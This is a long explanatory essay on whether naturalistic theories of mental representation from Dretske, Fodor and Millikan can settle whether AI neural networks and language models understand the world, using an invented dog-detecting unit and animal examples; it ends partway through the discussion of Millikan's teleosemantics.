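# Can theories of mental representation tell us whether AI systems understand the world?

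## What does it mean to say that understanding depends on representation?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that they compute with such states. Understanding seems to need them too, since it is hard to see how anyone could understand a war or an engine without some inner state that is about it. In the late twentieth century, the philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Daniel Dennett each tried to explain what makes a physical state about something, in terms a natural scientist could accept. Their explanations now bear on artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace much of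 the dispute over whether such systems understand anything to unstated assumptions about meaning and representation.

Suppose a driver on her way home reads a sign, "The bridge is out", and turns onto another road. She has understood the sign. Reading it put her in a new state, which is about a bridge two miles ahead that she cannot see. Together with her wish to get home and her knowledge of the local roads, that state explains why she turned. The state is a representation. Its content is what it represents, that the bridge is out. Its vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain. The sign's vehicle is paint on metal, and a radio bulletin or a cross on a map could carry the same content in a different vehicle. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as having causal powers and producing the behaviour, while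 the content shows why the behaviour made sense.

Now suppose that a crew repaired the bridge yesterday and forgot to take the sign down. The driver still turns off for the same reason, but her state is wrong about the bridge, an error called misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates three elements of misrepresentation, using the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is a state of the brain, the target is the newspaper, and the content is *cat*. The error lies in the mismatch between target and content. If a theory implies that a state could never be wrong about its object, most philosophers in this field conclude that the theory has not explained representation at all.

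### Why aboutness is hard to explain

The modern debate usually starts with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 took "direction toward an object" to be what makes a phenomenon mental. In 1957, Roderick Chisholm stated more precisely why this is hard to explain physically. A physical relation requires both of its terms to exist, so if Andrew kisses Kate, both of them exist. But Billy can love Santa, who doesn't exist. The driver's belief raises the same problem. After the repair, there is no gap in the road for her belief to be physically related to, and even when the sign was correct, it reported an absence. Chisholm concluded that it is hard to see how aboutness could be physical.

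Naturalistic theories of content are attempts to complete the sentence "state R has content C because …" without presupposing meaning. The explanation can be based on causes, information or biological functions, but it can include what somebody meant by R only if that meaning is itself explained in such terms.

Perhaps the oldest explanation of representation is resemblance. Aristotle compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring, and a photograph of the bridge does look like the bridge. But the bridge also resembles the photograph without representing it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists this asymmetry first among the constraints that theorists widely accept. Representation also doesn't require resemblance, since the words on the sign look nothing like a missing bridge. Resemblance is also too common to explain representation by itself, because with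 a little ingenuity one can find a similar structure in almost any two complicated things. Millière and Buckner make this point about structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among outside things. They argue that the match gives a state content only if the system uses it.

Causation looks more promising, since it connects the driver to one particular bridge. Martínez considers a toy theory, which he says nobody has ever held, that R has the content C if and only if C causes R. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same state in an observer. On the toy theory, that state means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", so an observer looking at the white wall has made no mistake. Similarly, the driver's state would mean "the bridge is out, or someone forgot to remove a sign", and she could never be wrong. Fodor called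 this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a problem about distance. A dog causes a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina, which are also causes of that state, so causation alone does not pick out the dog.

Human interpretation can explain what some things represent, but it has trouble explaining what people's own thoughts represent. A sign means what we take it to mean. Tree rings tell a forester the age of a tree, although, as Martínez remarks, nothing in the tree reads them. Scientists could likewise decide what a pattern of activity in the forester's brain represents, but that would establish only what it represents for them, not what it represents for the forester. Interpreting also requires thoughts with content, so if all content came from interpretation, every interpreter would need another interpreter.

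This is why philosophers distinguish original from derived content. The sign's content is derived because it depends on the highway department that put it up and on the conventions of English. On the usual view, the driver's belief has original content, which it would have even if nobody ever interpreted it. Dennett rejects this view, holding that the meanings of thoughts depend on interpretation just as the functions of artifacts do, and that no deeper fact determines them. So one cannot simply assume that people have original content and then ask whether a machine has it too.

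The four theories answer the problem in different ways.

- Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where one thing indicates another if its occurrence makes the other more probable.
- Fodor proposed that a state represents the kind of thing that causes it, provided that anything else which causes it does so only because that kind does.
- Millikan proposed that a state represents the condition that had to hold for the part of the system that uses it, its consumer, to do successfully what evolution or learning selected it to do.
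- Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing to it the beliefs and desires that it rationally ought to have.

Opinion among specialists has shifted. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes physical correlation, the starting point for Dretske and Fodor, as having once been the most popular approach. According to Martínez, theories based on biological function are now the most popular by a wide margin.

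### From representation to understanding

The link between these theories and understanding fits into a schema:

*A system S understands X only if S has states with content about X and uses those states suitably.*

Understanding requires both having a state with the right content and using it. Suppose a passenger reads the sign aloud and agrees that the bridge is out, but is still surprised when the car reaches the river. The passenger had a state with the right content but did nothing with it. A driver who turns off at the same junction every evening because she likes the view does what the sign recommends, but not because of anything she represents about the bridge. The words "only if" mean that both conditions are necessary for understanding, but whether they are enough is a separate question.

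Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have written a lot about suitable use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a group of views on which people who grasp how things hang together can do things that others cannot. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for the ability to draw a variety of inferences from a connection rather than merely accept it on someone's word. Kareem Khalifa doubts that any of this is special to understanding, because scientists use the same abilities whenever they evaluate explanations. His doubt doesn't affect the schema, which doesn't specify whether understanding takes more than good knowledge does.

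The demand for states with content has critics too. Supporters of embodied cognitive science hold that clever behaviour often replaces inner models. A fielder can catch a ball by computing where it will land, but she can also run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, and then she needs no representation of the landing point. Some philosophers suggest that a person may likewise grasp how a device works by handling it, before she forms any picture of its parts. These examples are strongest when the object is present and responds to what the person does. They do much less to explain how someone understands a bridge two miles away, and the schema is most plausible for understanding what is absent, past or merely possible.

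What understanding requires also depends on what is being understood. To understand a sentence is, roughly, to know how things would have to be for it to be true. To understand a situation is to see how its parts depend on one another, for example that the river rose and carried the bridge away, so the crossing downstream may be shut too. To understand a subject, such as hydraulics or the American Civil War, is to grasp a whole body of connected information. Philosophers call this last kind objectual understanding, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates it with Jonathan Kvanvig's example of understanding the presidency. Objectual understanding comes in degrees, which *Explicating objectual understanding* measures partly by how well a person can use a theory of the subject and partly by how well the theory fits the facts.

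A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. A tourist may understand the sentence on the sign but not know which roads on her map it affects. A bridge engineer who can't read the sign because it is in English may still know which roads are affected. We have no reason to expect these kinds of understanding to always occur together in machines, so the question of whether a chatbot "understands" has no definite answer until someone specifies what it is supposed to understand.

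Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a similar list for language models but start one step lower, with concepts. In their terms, a model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects different ways of describing or depicting a single thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding when it finds a compact rule behind many facts it would otherwise have to memorise. They add that the cruder mechanisms remain, so a model may use a rule to solve one problem and memorised information to solve the next. This is another reason to ask about understanding one task at a time.

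### How engineers train a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers *x* from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

The resulting numbers *a* are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for each input. Philosophers mostly look for a network's vehicles among its activations.

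Training sets the weights. Engineers start from random values, run an example through the network and score the output with a loss function, which produces a number, the loss, that is larger the worse the output is. An algorithm then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated over millions or billions of examples. Nobody specifies what a given unit should respond to, so finding out takes research.

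A language model is a network that learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "road" follows "The bridge was out, so she took another", a model that gave "road" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token draw on those at other tokens, so the activations at "she" can carry information about who was driving.

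Pretraining often covers trillions of words, and it produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, engineers turn this model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations, then adjusting it towards responses that human judges ranked higher for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Pretraining rewards agreement with a body of text, while post-training can reward correct answers. This difference matters to any theory on which a state's content depends on its history.

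Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a model which learned by predicting tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. The inference ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced eyes, which see. Rejecting the inference removes a bad argument against representation in language models but gives no argument for it.

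### Two uses of the word "representation"

Machine-learning researchers have long said that networks contain representations. Landau and Keren quote an influential 2015 article by Yann LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning as a set of "representation-learning" methods, in which each layer transforms the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. In an image classifier, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. "Representation" here means any internal encoding of the input that the network can use.

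In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the most permissive usage of "representation", which they find fairly common in machine learning. On this usage, any function of some data counts as a representation of that data unless it is constant, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This lets engineers compare encodings, and ask which of them a later layer could read most easily, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it provides no principle for identifying mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and who reaches left for an object on her right. The flip destroys no information, so her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Information alone therefore gives no ground for saying that her visual system has misrepresented where the object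 is.

Philosophers require more of a representation. Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories converge on two requirements: a vehicle must carry information about a thing, and the system must use this information to guide what it does. They find that these theories then add some account of function so that the vehicle can be wrong. Some authors are stricter and reserve "representation" for conscious, deliberate thought about what is not present, which rules out language models from the start. The two vocabularies also conflict over the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers who study the insides of networks use it sometimes for a pattern of activations (the vehicle) and sometimes for the property of the input that the pattern supposedly stands for (the content).

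Sliding from the engineers' sense of "representation" to the philosophers' can lead to conclusions that the data don't support. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared networks of different designs, some trained on images and some on text, by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The agreement grew as the networks became larger and more capable, and Huh and colleagues proposed that all of them are converging on a model of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept this as evidence of similar encodings but deny that it shows what the encodings are about, because even if two networks agreed on every similarity, a given state could represent dogs, dog-shaped outlines or the kind of photograph in which dogs appear. Gröger and colleagues (2026) have since proved that chance correlations increase as networks grow. When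 they corrected for this, many of the reported agreements disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

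## Does a state represent what reliably causes it?

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced the toy theory's bare causation with information. Dretske began with the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to work out how much a channel such as a telephone line can transmit. That theory is about averages over all the signals a source might send. Dretske wanted to know what information one particular signal carries, so averages didn't help him. As Dretske (1983) remarked in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married.

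His definition, in symbols, is this:

*A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.*

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is exactly 1. Background knowledge can make the same signal more informative. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight could move to only two squares, she can work out where it went once she learns that it did not go to one of them.

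The probabilities have to reflect some lawful dependence. Suppose that, by coincidence, your phone rings whenever a stranger in another town dials her sister. The ringing carries no information about the stranger, because it doesn't depend on what she does.

Dretske had two reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, he thought that copying should preserve information, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the threshold were 0.9, this could fail. In a chain of two links, each with a probability of 0.91, the probability from end to end could fall to about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each link meets it. Second, he wanted to keep information close to knowledge. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know before looking that it is red, and he saw no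 reason to say that you have the information either.

If the required probability is 1, nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. Dretske accepted this, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

### A unit that fires for dogs and foxes

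Take an invented image classifier and one unit inside it. Researchers show the network 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs, 50 show foxes and 850 show neither. The unit fires 100 times, for 95 of the dogs and 5 of the foxes. If these figures reflect how the unit dependably behaves, then:

- P(dog) = 100/1,000 = 0.10, and P(dog | firing) = 95/100 = 0.95
- P(dog or fox) = 150/1,000 = 0.15, and P(dog or fox | firing) = 100/100 = 1

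An engineer would call this a good dog detector that makes a few mistakes. On Dretske's definition, the unit carries the information "dog or fox" but not the information "dog". If its content is the information it carries, its responses to the five foxes were not mistakes.

This is the disjunction problem again. In Fodor's version, someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks it is a horse. A causal theory gives us as much reason to say that her thought meant *horse or cow on a dark night* and was true as to say that it meant *horse* and was false.

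A rule that drops the demand for certainty, and says only that a state represents whatever it makes much more probable, can favor a content that is too narrow. Firing makes "dog" 9.5 times as probable as before (0.95/0.10) and "dog or fox" only about 6.7 times (1/0.15), so the rule favors "dog" of the two. But if the five dogs that the unit missed were all standing in deep shade, firing makes "dog in good light" 10 times as probable (0.95/0.095). With that narrower content the unit missed nothing, just as widening the content to "dog or fox" turns false alarms into successes. Robert Cummins makes the point about misses in *Covariance II*, using cats as the example. Plenty of cats never cause a cat-thought in anyone, so a causal theorist has to explain why the thought means cats in general and not just the cats that do cause it.

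Dretske had another way of getting the probability up to 1. Whenever we measure something, we take some conditions for granted, such as that the meter's spring isn't broken. He called these the channel conditions. We ignore far-fetched possibilities when we ask what information a signal carries, just as we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. If foxes are that far-fetched where the classifier is used, we can ignore them, and the unit's firing carries the information that there is a dog. Dretske admitted that which possibilities count is partly a pragmatic matter. His account makes sense of ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't explain error. If a fox does make the unit fire, the firing doesn't carry the information that there is a dog, because there isn't one.

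Explaining error would not be enough to solve the disjunction problem. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make a person think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that she has made no mistake. We still need to know why her thought is about dogs rather than about things that are either dogs or questions.

### Dretske's repair: a job acquired by learning

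Dretske had to explain how a state could keep its content while failing to carry the matching information. In 1981 he proposed that the state gets its content during a learning period. A teacher makes sure that a child's state responds to real dogs in good light, and if a fox triggers the state after the lesson, the child falsely believes it is a dog. Fodor's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is that a fox would also have triggered the state during the lesson, so we could equally say that the child learned to detect dogs or foxes. We can't answer that the teacher meant dogs, because a naturalistic theory can't rely on what somebody meant. Fodor also doubted that learning ever has a definite end, but this matters less for a network whose engineers stop changing its weights on a known date.

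Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a larger role. It starts from a puzzle about action. In Lockery and Stich's example, a man named Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one there. He also walks there because nerve impulses make his muscles contract. If biologists can explain the contractions without mentioning what Fred believes, there seems to be nothing left for the content of his belief to explain.

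Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room cools below 68 degrees, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat, which turns on the heating. But the drop doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than the washing machine. It does so because someone wired it that way, and Dretske called that person's work a structuring cause.

Dretske then argued that what a state indicates can be a structuring cause. A postman, for example, might have a brain state that tends to occur when dogs are present. After a few bites, this state starts to make him step back from the gate. A state that occurred near letterboxes would not have come to control his legs in this way, because stepping back from letterboxes would not have prevented any bites. So the state controls his legs *because* it indicated dogs, and on Dretske's view this gives it the function of indicating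 dogs. If a fox behind a hedge triggers the state tonight, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog, much as a fuel gauge misrepresents a tank full of water. The content also helps explain why he steps back. A neural event moved his legs tonight, but the state is connected to his legs because of what it used to indicate.

To test this account on the invented unit, researchers would need the training record as well as the finished network. Suppose the classifier can sound an alarm, and training has given the unit a large weight on that output. Researchers could switch the unit off and check whether the alarm stops sounding for dogs. Then they could retrain the network from the same starting values, but shuffle the unit's activations among the images so that its firing no longer correlates with dogs. If the weight stays small this time, the unit came to control the alarm in the original training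 because it indicated dogs.

Whether the state acquired the function of indicating dogs, or dogs and foxes, depends on how training treated foxes. If alarms for foxes increased the loss, the weight grew because of the dogs and despite the foxes, which favours "dog". If alarms for foxes reduced the loss as much as alarms for dogs did, "dog or fox" is the better answer. If the training set contained no foxes, Fodor's objection applies again. A defender of Dretske can reply that functions depend on what actually happened, and that no fox contributed to this one. That is a fair reply about foxes, but it doesn't rule out that the state represents a doggish look, since every dog in the training set had one.

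Dretske discussed this kind of rival in a 1986 paper, using marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of safe water, or that they correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that an organism this simple gives us no good reason to prefer the first description. But if an organism can also sense temperature, and either cue can make it turn away from the surface, the state that makes it turn goes along with the safe water that both cues signal, rather than with either cue alone. If the organism can also learn new cues, there is no fixed list of cues for the state to represent. By this reasoning, we would have more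 reason to say that a unit represents dogs if it responded to photographs, barking and newly learned signs of dogs than if it responded only to a certain arrangement of ears and muzzle.

Cummins objects that this argument doesn't need functions. It rules out the single cue because the state wouldn't vary with it even in ideal conditions, and one can say that without mentioning functions. The argument also doesn't rule out foxes, unless someone can say which conditions are ideal without assuming that the state means *dog*. This objection is strong against the 1986 paper but weaker against the account of learning in *Explaining Behavior*, because a state that varies equally well with two things may have acquired its function because of only one of them.

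Cummins also points out that creatures learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. During training, the invented unit probably never raised the probability that a dog was present to 1, so on the 1981 definition it never indicated dogs. Letting a state indicate whatever it makes more probable would fix this. That proposal failed as an account of content because it favoured "dog in good light", but it does less harm here, where the history of the state's job has to determine the content and the probabilities only have to show that the state was useful.

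### Fodor's repair: asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted content to depend on how a state is connected to the world now, whatever its past. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, contrasts his "synchronic" account with Dretske's "genetic" one, and argues that neither achieves what its author hoped for. Fodor's idea was that foxes cause dog-thoughts only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs didn't cause such thoughts, foxes wouldn't either. But if we learned to tell foxes apart, dogs would go on causing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state X means *dog* if three conditions hold:

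1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not merely a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition excludes dependence that is only historical, as with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but nobody thinks that salivating means *food*. Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell could still make it salivate even if food no longer did.

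To test the theory on the invented unit, one has to break the connection with dogs and see what happens to foxes, and then do the reverse. The trouble is that a connection can break in more than one way. Cummins works through the possibilities for someone who mistakes shrews for mice, and the same reasoning applies to the unit:

| Change | Do dogs still make the unit fire? | Do foxes? |
|---|---|---|
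| Disconnect the unit from the features that dogs and foxes share | No | No |
| Retrain the network to tell foxes from dogs | Yes | No |
| Alter the photographs so that dogs no longer look like dogs | No | Yes |

Fodor's asymmetry holds if we break the connection with dogs by disconnecting the shared features, and the connection with foxes by retraining the network. It fails if we alter the dogs instead, because foxes still make the unit fire. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against simply stipulating which change to consider in each case, but he objects that a theory which needs such stipulations no longer explains why the state means what it does.

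In an artificial network, researchers could test the claim that dogs are the more basic cause instead of stipulating it. They could retrain one copy of the network to ignore foxes while still responding to dogs, retrain another to do the opposite, and compare how much the weights had to change. Ignoring foxes would probably take the smaller change, since the unit responds to 95 dogs and only 5 foxes. But this test would not explain why the size of a change in the weights should determine what a unit means.

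Cummins also doubts that content follows the dependence even where the dependence is clear. He imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are rare, so the children practise on shrews, and one child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. She would not have learned to respond to shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she couldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, yet her thought is about mice, since she knows that only mice work in the potion. Fodor would reply that only her present dispositions count, not how she learned. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc, though it follows from the same condition Fodor needs for Pavlov's dogs.

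The doggish look causes trouble for Fodor's theory too. Suppose dogs trigger a state only through one particular look. If the look stopped triggering the state, so would dogs. But if dogs came to look different, the old look would still trigger it. The connection with the look is therefore the basic one, so on Fodor's theory the state should mean the look. In people, many different sights and sounds lead to the same thought, so no single look is basic. Even then, each look would still trigger the thought if dogs stopped looking that way, so its effect doesn't depend on dogs as the theory requires. An image classifier is closer to the single-look case, because everything it receives arrives as pixels.

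Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected separately that some causes bypass perception. A microelectrode in the right place could presumably produce a dog-thought whether or not dogs could produce one. Researchers routinely intervene on artificial networks in a similar way. They can set a unit's activation to any value, and their ability to do so does not depend on dogs. Taken literally, the second condition fails for every unit that anyone can edit.

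Robert Rupert's "best test" theory avoids this difficulty by counting only actual encounters. Under this theory, a simple mental term for a natural kind, such as a species or a chemical substance, refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. For the invented unit, the efficiency of dogs is 0.95 (95/100) and that of foxes is 0.10 (5/50), so the answer is "dog", as an engineer would have said at the start. But the theory covers only natural kinds, and it can go wrong even there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that asking a small child what animal goes "oink" may be a more reliable way to make her think of pigs than showing her one. The example also doesn't quite fit the theory, because the unit has encountered only photographs of dogs.

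Perhaps the deepest objection to asymmetric dependence is that it may presuppose the meaning it should explain. If foxes trigger a state only because dogs do, the natural explanation is that the state means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor can't use that explanation without arguing in a circle. A better explanation for a trained network is that training gave weight to certain shapes because dogs had them, and foxes have some of the same shapes. This explains the dependence without assuming meaning, but it relies on the network's history, the kind of fact Dretske used.

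Both philosophers offered their conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, partly because people can think about numbers, which cause nothing, and about unicorns, which don't exist. So a network's state that fails one of these tests may still represent something.

### What Dretske thought computers lacked

Dretske thought that voltmeters, thermometers and radios carry information, as minds do. In 1983 he argued that people differ from these devices by discarding most of the information they receive. You may see 28 people in a room at a glance without coming to believe that there are 28, although your experience contained that information. Similarly, seeing an apple gives you its colour, its size and the bowl it is in, but the belief that it is an apple leaves all of this out. Dretske applied the same standard to computers. A computer that merely passed on everything it received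 would not recognise the letter A, because recognition requires it to discard the size, colour and orientation of each example and produce one type of internal state for all of them.

By that standard the invented unit does the right sort of thing, since it responds in the same way to 95 different-looking dogs. But in "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske wrote that his inability to speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium did not make him any less of a thinking being, whereas even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, summarises the claim as saying that people can respond to a symbol's meaning, while machines and animals respond only to the symbol itself.

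A pocket calculator turns "7 + 5" into "12" because of how its circuits respond to certain voltages. If everyone agreed tomorrow that "7" stood for nine, the calculator would work exactly as before, and only our reading of the display would change. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, concluded that computers do not deal in numerical information in the true sense, because symbols must be relevant to whatever manipulates them to count as information. So a machine does not deal in information just because it processes symbols that mean something to us.

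Beckermann replied that the contrast doesn't exist, because a symbol's meaning plays no part in what the symbol causes, even when it affects a person. Dretske knew how serious this difficulty was, and he compared it to putting money into a vending machine. The machine responds to a coin's size and shape, not its value. If beliefs affect our muscles in the same way, their content makes no difference to what we do, and people are in the same position as calculators.

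Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* uses learning to show how meaning can help explain what people do, and its account suggests what a machine would need. A state's meaning helps explain behaviour if the state came to control that behaviour because of what it indicated, even if the meaning has no effect of its own at the moment of action. An ordinary program fails this condition, or at least the explanation depends on a programmer, who connected the symbol to the output because she knew what it would stand for. Learning can remove the programmer from the explanation, because the connection then develops from the correlation between the state and what it indicates.

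Dretske's later essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works" argues in the same spirit that a recipe for a thought can't include thoughts among its ingredients, not even the interpretations of onlookers, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes on the essay from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske agrees with the philosopher John Searle that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for a mind. But Dretske thought the missing ingredient was common enough to buy at a hardware store, in the form of a compass. It is harder to use such indicators to build a system that can also be wrong, and Dretske's answer for beliefs was learning.

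Dretske died in 2013, before transformers existed, so he never assessed today's networks. The invented unit fits much of his account. No engineer chose it to detect dogs, and its connection to the alarm strengthened because its firing correlated with the presence of dogs. But Dretske modelled this process on conditioning in animals, where a reward usually meets one of the learner's needs. The postman's state acquired its function because dogs had bitten *him*. A lower loss meets no obvious need of the network, so whether the unit represents dogs on Dretske's theory depends on whether needs are part of the theory or only a feature of his examples.

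## Does what a state represents depend on what it was selected to do?

Dretske looked for a state's function in what the state indicated in the past, whereas Ruth Millikan looks for it in what the rest of the system uses the state for. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains why a theory of content needs functions. If a driver still believes a bridge is out after a crew has repaired it, the belief is a false representation, but a puddle on the road doesn't represent anything. A theory that mentions only some relation between true thoughts and the world can't distinguish the false belief from the puddle, because both lack that relation.

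Millikan therefore asks first what relation to the world a state is *supposed* to have, and then whether it has that relation. She has to explain "supposed" without mentioning anybody's intentions, so she appeals to natural selection and similar processes.

### Functions, users and Normal conditions

The proper function of a thing is the effect that explains why things of its kind kept being reproduced. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a proper function. The effect may be rare: *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Because functions depend on history, a thing can also have a function that it is unable to perform, as a malformed heart does if it can't pump blood.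 Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* attaches considerable importance to this, since a theory of error needs things that can fail to perform their functions and still have them.

A representation is made by a producer and used by a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls the muscles. Selection has shaped the producer and consumer to fit each other.

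To find the content, we look at past occasions on which consumers did what selection favoured them for doing, and ask what the world had to be like for the representation to help them do it. Millikan calls this a Normal condition. The capital N marks that she means the conditions under which the function was historically performed, however unusual they were. Diving did beavers good only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. There was also oxygen in the air on those occasions, but the oxygen doesn't explain why it paid to dive after a splash. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general formula:

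*If a consumer responds to R by doing B, and its biological purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E.*

Many representations belong to a system in which differences between signals correspond to differences in the world. When a honeybee returns from a patch of flowers, the angle of its dance on the comb matches the direction of the flowers relative to the sun, and the length of each run matches their distance. Even a dance that no bee has performed before has content, because a single rule maps each possible dance to a place, and bees that followed dances in the past found nectar only when it was at the place given by the rule. The rule depends on how the bees that follow the dance respond to it. If they had evolved to fly in the opposite direction, the same dance would represent nectar on the other side of the hive.

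Millikan needs something similar for people, who constantly have thoughts that nobody has had before. She compares these thoughts to a chameleon's colours. Selection favoured the mechanism that changes the skin's colour because it hid chameleons from predators. When the mechanism produces a new pattern to match a new background, that pattern has the function of hiding that particular chameleon against that background. In the same way, the mechanisms that form beliefs can give a function to someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps, although no ancestor held it. This answers the complaint that selection is too slow to give content to new thoughts. It is much less clear how the theory would explain thoughts about quarks, because quarks are everywhere and so could not have made the difference between an ancestor's success and failure.

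### How a signal can be false most of the time

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up. Papineau asks us to suppose that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and airplanes, though he doesn't claim that real vervets are like this.

Some invented figures show why selection might allow this. Suppose an eagle is present for only 3 of every 100 calls. Suppose also that the effort of looking up does a monkey 1 unit of harm, and failing to notice an eagle does 1,000. Over 100 calls, a monkey that always looks up suffers 100 units of harm and avoids as many as 3,000. The probability of an eagle, given the call, is only 0.03, so on Dretske's 1981 definition the call doesn't carry the information that there is an eagle. On Millikan's theory the call means "eagle", because looking up helped the monkeys only when there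 was an eagle, so 97 of every 100 calls are wrong.

Critics object that evolution rewards success rather than truth, and that a false belief can lead to success. For example, a thirsty monkey might wrongly believe that there is water in a stream, set off towards it and find a pool on the way. Papineau replies that the monkey was lucky. The belief's job was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that a signal can also be correct by accident. If a frog's visual system misfires just as a fly goes past, the frog catches the fly, and the signal was correct even though the fly did not cause it. A theory that identified content with a state's actual causes would have trouble describing this case.

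### The frog and the bacterium

Frogs snap at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and in a pond this usually gets them fed. Philosophers have proposed several contents for the visual state that triggers the tongue. They differ over which snaps are mistakes:

| Candidate content | Is it a mistake to snap at a plastic pellet? | Is it a mistake to snap at an edible beetle? |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of light on the retina | No | No |
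| Something small, dark and moving | No | No |
| A fly | Yes | Yes |
| Frog food | Yes | No |
| Small, dark, moving food | Yes | No |

Millikan chooses "frog food" as the content of the frog's state. The frog's digestive system is one of the state's consumers, and snapping helped it do its job only when the tongue brought back something edible, whether a fly or a beetle.

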